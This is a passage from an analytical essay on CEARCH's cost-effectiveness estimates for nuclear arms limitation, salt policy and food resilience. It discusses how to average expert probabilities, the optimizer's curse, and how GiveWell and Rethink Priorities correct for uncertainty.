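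The result also depends on the weights. With equal weights, the geometric mean still gives 21x, or about 10x after including the 48% factor that the published estimate seems to omit.

### Is the low figure too low?

Two days after his first comment, Denkenberger gave a reason for a higher figure: the three countries' decisions may be correlated, which would make a joint agreement more likely than the product of their individual chances suggests. Tan had defined each country's chance as conditional on the other two agreeing, and on that definition his numbers look very low. If Russia and China had already accepted a limit of 350 warheads, it is hard to believe that the United States would refuse more than 99 times in 100.

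Suppose Russia has a 0.1% chance of agreeing, and each of the others then has a 50% chance of following. The chance that all of them agree is 0.025%, and the campaign's estimated cost-effectiveness is about 87x. If each has only a 10% chance of following, the estimate falls to 3.5x.

Denkenberger also argued that persuading just one country would significantly reduce the expected damage. Tan assumes that harm is proportional to the number of warheads, and his model of a war between NATO and Russia has 2,100. An American cut to 350 would remove 750, more than half of the reduction from cuts by both sides. Even a 0.01% chance of achieving half the full benefit would give a cost-effectiveness of about 17x. But persuading the American government to make a one-sided cut would be much harder than persuading it to agree to a treaty, so even 0.01% could be optimistic.

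These points are reasons to raise the inside view, but they don't justify the arithmetic average. That average makes sense if each weight is the chance that the view is correct. Someone who thought there was a 1 in 11 chance that the campaign resembled past treaty talks, and that it would otherwise fail, should estimate a 1.5% chance of success. But Tan's objections to the 17% estimate imply that it is too high for any campaign by outsiders, so it should not get a 1 in 11 chance of being right.

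In March 2024, Tan told Grilo that he had generally moved towards geometric means where estimates differ because of their methods. He would still use arithmetic means where the differences are real, such as when an intervention affects some people more than others. He drew the same distinction in another comment. Under that rule, the arsenal estimate should use a geometric mean, since both numbers describe the same campaign. Tan also told Grilo that the arsenal report was "definitely superseded/out-of-date".

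Geometric means have their own weakness, because they make the answer depend heavily on guesses about small probabilities. Tan cautioned, when discussing models for choosing countries, that multiplying makes a result more sensitive to errors in individual inputs. If he had gone no lower than 1% for any country in the arsenal report, Grilo's method would have given about 1x instead of 0.03x. Tan had no evidence that could distinguish a 1% chance of persuading Russia from a 0.1% chance.

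Tan's yearly probability of nuclear war has the same problem. He combined five estimates, ranging from 0.00003% (his own inside view) to 2.21% (a survey of experts), into a weighted arithmetic average of 0.6%. A geometric average with the same weights is about 0.03%, and using it would divide every multiple in the table above by a further 20.

### The same dispute over nuclear winter

Grilo made a similar objection to CEARCH's intermediate report on sudden global cooling. Stan Pinsent, the CEARCH researcher who wrote it, had three estimates of the chance that a large nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter: 60%, 8.96% and 0.0355%. He combined them using the mean of a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, and got 20.2%. Their arithmetic mean is 23%.

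Grilo preferred the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), which gives 3.61%. Nuclear winter makes up over 95% of the threat in the report, so the estimate for the resilient food pilot falls almost in proportion, from 14x to about 2.5x. Grilo supported his choice with data from Metaculus, where geometric methods had combined forecasts more accurately than arithmetic means.

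Pinsent replied that CEARCH had switched to the geometric mean as its default a few months earlier and was considering the geometric mean of odds for probabilities. He defended an exception here because he had only three forecasts, two of them in-house, and one was over a hundred times smaller than the others. Some experts think nuclear winter would almost inevitably follow a large nuclear war while others think it very unlikely, and he felt it would be "unjustifiably confident" to settle on 2%. Grilo answered that using a mean that practically ignores the lowest forecast is the overconfident choice.

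Pinsent's case is stronger than Tan's was for the treaty. Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and it is reasonable to give each side some chance of being right. But there is so little evidence that 20% is hardly better supported than 4%.

The disagreement is also smaller than it appears from these percentages. Grilo estimated in the same discussion that the climatic effects of a large nuclear war would starve 4.43% of humanity, compared with 6.16% in CEARCH's model. Using his figure would reduce 14x only to about 10x. His correction to the probability alone implies that about 1.1% of humanity would starve, a quarter of his own estimate.

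### A 25% chance for food policy

CEARCH's later work on the same catastrophes uses a much higher chance of political success. For *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* (2024), Pinsent asked policy experts about a five-year campaign by two people. On average, they gave it a 25% chance of achieving a significant policy breakthrough in one country. That is almost three times Tan's latest figure for salt and about 17 times his figure for arsenals.

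Part of the gap is reasonable, because the campaign asks for much less. It would achieve a breakthrough if just one government funded research on resilient foods, assessed the risks to its food supply or wrote a response plan. None of these measures removes weapons or raises food prices. A 25% chance over five years is also a little under 6% a year, which is less than Tan's first estimate for a sodium tax.

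But the experts work on policy for global catastrophes and may overrate what such work can achieve, so a record of similar campaigns would be a useful check. A campaign that is easier to win may also do less good. CEARCH acknowledges that there is little evidence on how much a breakthrough would improve the response to a real famine. If the campaign had the 9% chance of success that Tan gives to salt policy, its estimated cost-effectiveness would fall from 30x to about 11x, and at 3% it would be under 4x.

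## How does CEARCH correct for the optimizer's curse, and what happens to the ranking?

A CEARCH model contains many uncertain numbers besides the chance of success. Even if the errors in those numbers are unbiased, choosing the cause with the highest result favours causes whose errors inflated their results. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The optimizer's curse* and proposed a statistical remedy.

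In an example quoted on the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page, three options each have a true value of zero. An analyst makes an unbiased estimate of each, with a random error whose standard deviation is one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate by 0.85.

The problem grows with the number of options. With 20 options, roughly the number of causes CEARCH has researched, the highest estimate would average about 1.87. Since CEARCH's results range over several orders of magnitude, it makes sense to measure their errors in powers of ten. If 20 causes were all truly at 1x and the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of ten, the highest estimate would usually be about 70x.

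The optimizer's curse causes less expected disappointment when the options' true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they reran a faulty simulation for a correction to the paper. This helps CEARCH, since some causes are surely much better than others, but the errors in its estimates are also large.

### Warnings, deeper research and a factor of three

CEARCH's reports carry a standard warning. In the arsenal limitation report, Tan wrote that the estimate would "almost certainly fall" with deeper research, but still published 5,000x without adjusting it for the expected fall.

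When deeper research lowered the salt estimate from 300x to 80x in April 2023, CEARCH thought the biggest single reason was probably its more pessimistic costing, since it now expected a campaign to need three years rather than one. That looks more like ordinary optimism about how long things take than a random error in one report. Optimism that affects every early estimate equally would not change the ranking, but random errors could, because they affect some causes more than others.

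The 10x rule also makes deeper research one-sided, because CEARCH corrects errors that inflate a cause's estimate but rarely finds those that lower it. Tan's shallow estimate for work on productivity was 5,582 DALYs per USD 100,000, or 9x, and the cause did not advance to deeper research.

Tan's threefold adjustment comes on top of this. He based it on an internal comparison, which found that GiveWell estimates individual items more strictly and makes more adjustments than CEARCH. He put CEARCH's grantmaking at a nominal 30x to 50x, then gave 9x to 15x as his more conservative guess, with high uncertainty.

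Grilo asked whether the same adjustment should apply to CEARCH's estimate for Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. CEARCH had estimated the cost-effectiveness of donations to it at 13x, which would fall to 4.33x if divided by three. Tan replied that the adjustment was specific to comparisons with GiveWell's own modelling. He didn't think CEARCH was systematically more optimistic than other organisations, at least in its deep reports, and he thought the Giving What We Can result was probably still roughly the right size.

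The factor of three corrects for a difference in strictness between two organisations, so CEARCH would need it even if it had studied only one cause and had nothing to select from.

### The published ranking

The table gives CEARCH's results with their dates and stages, and adds Tan's division by three.

| Intervention | Date and stage | DALYs per USD 100,000 | GiveWell multiple | Divided by three |
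|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear abolition | October 2022, shallow | 248 | 0.4x | 0.13x |
| Fungal vaccines | October 2022, shallow | 1,104 | 1.7x | 0.6x |
| Asteroid defence | October 2022, shallow | 1,352 | 2.1x | 0.7x |
| Arms limitation | February 2023, shallow | 3,341,695 | 5,000x | 1,700x |
| Salt policy (sodium tax only) | November 2022, shallow | 190,927 | 300x | 100x |
| Salt policy (five policies) | April 2023, intermediate | 49,419 | 80x | 27x |
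| Salt policy (five policies) | August 2025 text, deep | 23,168 | 30x | 10x |
| Resilient-food pilot | By February 2024, intermediate | 10,000 | 14x | 4.7x |
| Food-resilience advocacy | 2024, deep | 24,000 | 30x | 10x |

Some of these multiples vary with rounding. CEARCH's *Shallow Report on Fungal Diseases*, for example, gives the vaccines as around 2x.

CEARCH changed the food intervention between stages, as it did for nuclear war and salt, moving from a pilot study of one resilient food to advocacy for better government planning. The two estimates therefore measure different interventions, so the apparent rise from 14x to 30x is not an exception to the rule that estimates fall with deeper research.

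In the advocacy report, CEARCH also put the yearly chance of at least 1°C of cooling over land at about 1 in 400, ten times the probability in the pilot study's model, with volcanoes rather than nuclear war as the main source. Most of the expected harm now came from mild and moderate cooling, which governments could largely handle by keeping trade open and feeding people the grain that normally goes to livestock.

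Food-resilience advocacy, at 24,000 DALYs, and salt policy, at 23,168, end up almost level. The gap is under 4%, smaller than the difference between the two rounded figures, 24,000 and 25,000, that CEARCH gives for the food campaign in a single summary. In October 2023, CEARCH put salt policy at about 36,620 DALYs, roughly 50% higher than the food estimate it published in 2024. The *Deep Report on Hypertension* now gives 23,168 for salt policy, and this revision put food slightly ahead.

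Diabetes policy, the third cause that CEARCH recommends after deep research, ranks above both at 35,135 DALYs, or 50x. Its estimate fell eighteenfold from 634,277 at the shallow stage, compared with about eightfold for salt.

### How uncertain are the food estimates?

CEARCH calculated a single cost-effectiveness estimate for the resilient-food pilot and also ran a simulation. Pinsent replaced most of the inputs with probability distributions, chosen mainly by judgement, and drew 3,000 samples. The pilot did less good per dollar than a GiveWell top charity in 53% of the samples, and at least 10 times as much in only 18%.

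The median result is therefore just under 1x, even though the average is 14x. A minority of very favourable scenarios accounts for most of the value. If the results are roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the two percentages imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

The simulation shows how uncertain the estimate is but doesn't correct it. Pinsent gave each distribution the same average as the original input, so if an input was too high, the average of its distribution was too high as well.

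Grilo reviewed CEARCH's work before publication and concluded that its advocacy estimate, 32.9x before rounding, should be about 4x. He roughly halved the estimate by lowering CEARCH's death rates, mainly for mild cooling events. CEARCH gives a mild cooling event an 80% chance of killing nobody, an 18% chance of killing 3% of humanity because food trade stops, and a 2% chance of killing 6% because countries also fail to adapt.

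Grilo compared this with the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815, which cooled cropland by about 1°C. He calculated that CEARCH's assumptions for a world without food trade imply that about 2.6% of humanity would die. He estimated that the eruption killed 0.2% of Europe's population, even after multiplying the deaths he attributed to it by 14 to allow for unrecorded ones.

Pinsent answered that few people in 1815 depended on imported food, whereas the famines in his model come mainly from a collapse in trade. A famine that killed 1% of humanity, spread across Asia and Africa, might also have gone unnoticed at the time. He accepted that his model was very sensitive to this assumption. His point about trade seems good, but it also means there is little historical evidence for his figures.

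Grilo also expected poverty and malnutrition to fall faster than CEARCH did. This would leave fewer people for the policy to save and cut its persistence from 25 baseline years to about 18. Pinsent replied that people could starve even in a world without extreme poverty if trade broke down.

These two changes would reduce the estimate to about 12x. Grilo then divided it by three because he expected it to keep falling. It had already dropped to around a tenth of its original value during his review, and he thought CEARCH relied too heavily on experts in catastrophic risk, who would tend to overrate work in their own field. Pinsent agreed that the experts probably did overrate it, but pointed out that only two of the seven worked on food resilience. Grilo also worried that a grant for advocacy would free an organisation to spend its other money on less useful research, an effect CEARCH left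 out of its calculation.

ALLFED, which would be a natural recipient of this money, thought the same report underestimated the likelihood of nuclear war, the number of detonations and the amount of soot. Pinsent reran his nuclear model to test these points. In the original run, a quarter of wars caused more than 0.66°C of cooling. That threshold rose to 1.24°C when he considered only wars with over 1,000 detonations, and to 3°C when he assumed much more soot. The cooling in these runs therefore depends less on the number of weapons than on how smoke behaves, which nobody can test at full scale.

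### When a discount changes the order

Dividing every estimate by three doesn't change the ranking, but it can move some causes below a fixed threshold, as it does with the resilient-food pilot. A correction for random error can change the ranking, because it reduces a noisy estimate more than a precise one.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, meaning a belief about how good causes usually are, and moves the new estimate towards it by an amount that depends on the estimate's likely error. As an illustration, suppose that causes typically sit at 1x, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. On a log10 scale, the adjusted median is then

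log10(estimate) × 1 / (1 + error²)

An estimate of 30x is 1.48 on this scale. With an error of 0.3, the formula gives 1.48 / 1.09 = 1.36, or about 23x. With an error of 1.0, it gives 1.48 / 2 = 0.74, or about 5.5x. The table also gives the means, and the same figures for arms limitation.

| Original estimate | Error, in orders of magnitude | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30x | 0.3 | 23x | 28x |
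| 30x | 1.0 | 5.5x | 21x |
| 5,000x | 1.0 | 71x | 270x |
| 5,000x | 2.0 | 5.5x | 46x |

The means are higher because an uncertain cause has some chance of being extraordinarily good. A donor who wants to maximise expected value, as CEARCH does, should use the mean, which leaves the two 30x causes fairly close. The gap is fourfold for a donor who distrusts long tails and so uses something nearer the median.

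The choice matters even more for arms limitation. Switching between two ways of averaging its chance of success changes the estimate by about five orders of magnitude, so an error of 2.0 is not excessive. With that error, arms limitation ranks well below a precisely estimated 30x cause by the median but still above it by the mean.

The errors in this table are assumptions. An error of 1.0 is close to the spread in CEARCH's simulation of the resilient-food pilot. For salt, a useful comparison is GiveWell's *Dietary Salt Modification for Reducing Cardiovascular Risk*, which assesses a programme to promote salt substitutes among about 40 million people. Its result ranges from 8x to 21x on GiveWell's own scale, depending on how many people would switch, which corresponds to an error of about 0.3. But 0.3 is probably too low for CEARCH's salt estimate, because lobbying for salt policy adds political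 uncertainty and the estimate has fallen several times.

The prior is also debatable. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, recommends Smith and Winkler's paper and notes that it uses hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method estimates the prior from the whole set of options. CEARCH's latest results for 24 interventions have a median of 3x and a standard deviation of 1.1 orders of magnitude, though errors account for some of that spread. Centring the prior on 3x instead of 1x would give the two 30x causes medians of about 25x and 9.5x.

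### How GiveWell and Rethink Priorities handle the problem

GiveWell tries to correct for the curse before it calculates the final estimate. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) describes how GiveWell lowers individual inputs that look implausible. One trial found that treating children for intestinal worms raised their adult incomes by 10% a year. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, because nobody has replicated the result and the children's schooling improved too little to explain it. It counts 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements, but makes little or no adjustment to the evidence for seasonal malaria medicine.

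GiveWell's adjustments penalise the weakest evidence most, so they can change the order of programmes. CEARCH also discounts the studies behind its health policies, so the two organisations differ more in strictness than in principle. GiveWell prefers discounting studies to shrinking the final result because its researchers find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a final result of 30x is. It admits that it can't check whether the adjustments bring its estimates closer to the truth, since it rarely observes the true values.

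Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's contest for critics, proposed a stricter rule, under which GiveWell would simulate each programme and rank it by a pessimistic result, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell declined, arguing that it had already made its inputs sceptical and would be correcting twice. The rule would heavily penalise catastrophe work, because almost any protection against a rare event would look poor in most scenarios. Under the lognormal approximation, the resilient-food pilot's 20th percentile is about 0.08x.

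In 2026, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also compares causes, launched a fund based on a model that doesn't rely on one ranking. The model estimates the effects of several charitable funds over six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away. For each period, it calculates results under eight attitudes to risk. These include simply maximising expected value, discounting optimistic scenarios, and giving extra weight to avoiding harm.

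The model then scores each fund under 14 worldviews, which differ in how they weigh the future, animals and risk, and divides the money according to how much credence Rethink Priorities gives each worldview. This limits the effect of a single estimate that is too high by chance, because no cause automatically receives all the money, but it does not remove errors from the estimates. Rethink Priorities acknowledged, in reply to a reader, that giving even a modest weight to effects beyond 500 years can make catastrophe funds dominate a worldview's scores. The model includes worldviews that give those effects no weight.

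### What CEARCH did with its own ranking

CEARCH dropped arms limitation despite giving it its highest cost-effectiveness estimate. Tan told Grilo in May 2025 that it had done so perhaps two years earlier, partly because small changes in method moved the estimate so much. He guessed that the estimate might fall by a couple of orders of magnitude, but that would still leave it at about 50x, above food resilience at 30x. He must therefore have given weight to how fragile the estimate was, as well as to its likely size after more research.

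CEARCH now preferred food security policies for a nuclear or volcanic winter, particularly common-sense measures on trade, moving crops and redistributing food. Early in 2025 it finished evaluating proposals from ALLFED and other policy organisations, and recommended grants to donors interested in catastrophic risks. No donor had shown concrete interest, so CEARCH had moved no money to the area. By then it had funded, or advised others to fund, nutrition policy and mental health. Although food resilience and salt policy were nearly tied, their funding was far from equal.

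Tan added that effective altruists neglect nuclear risk more than AI or biological risks. CEARCH does not appear to have published a cost-effectiveness estimate for AI policy, so AI policy is not in this ranking. None of CEARCH's reports on the EA Forum covers it, the latest being a January 2026 study of charitable giving in Asia.
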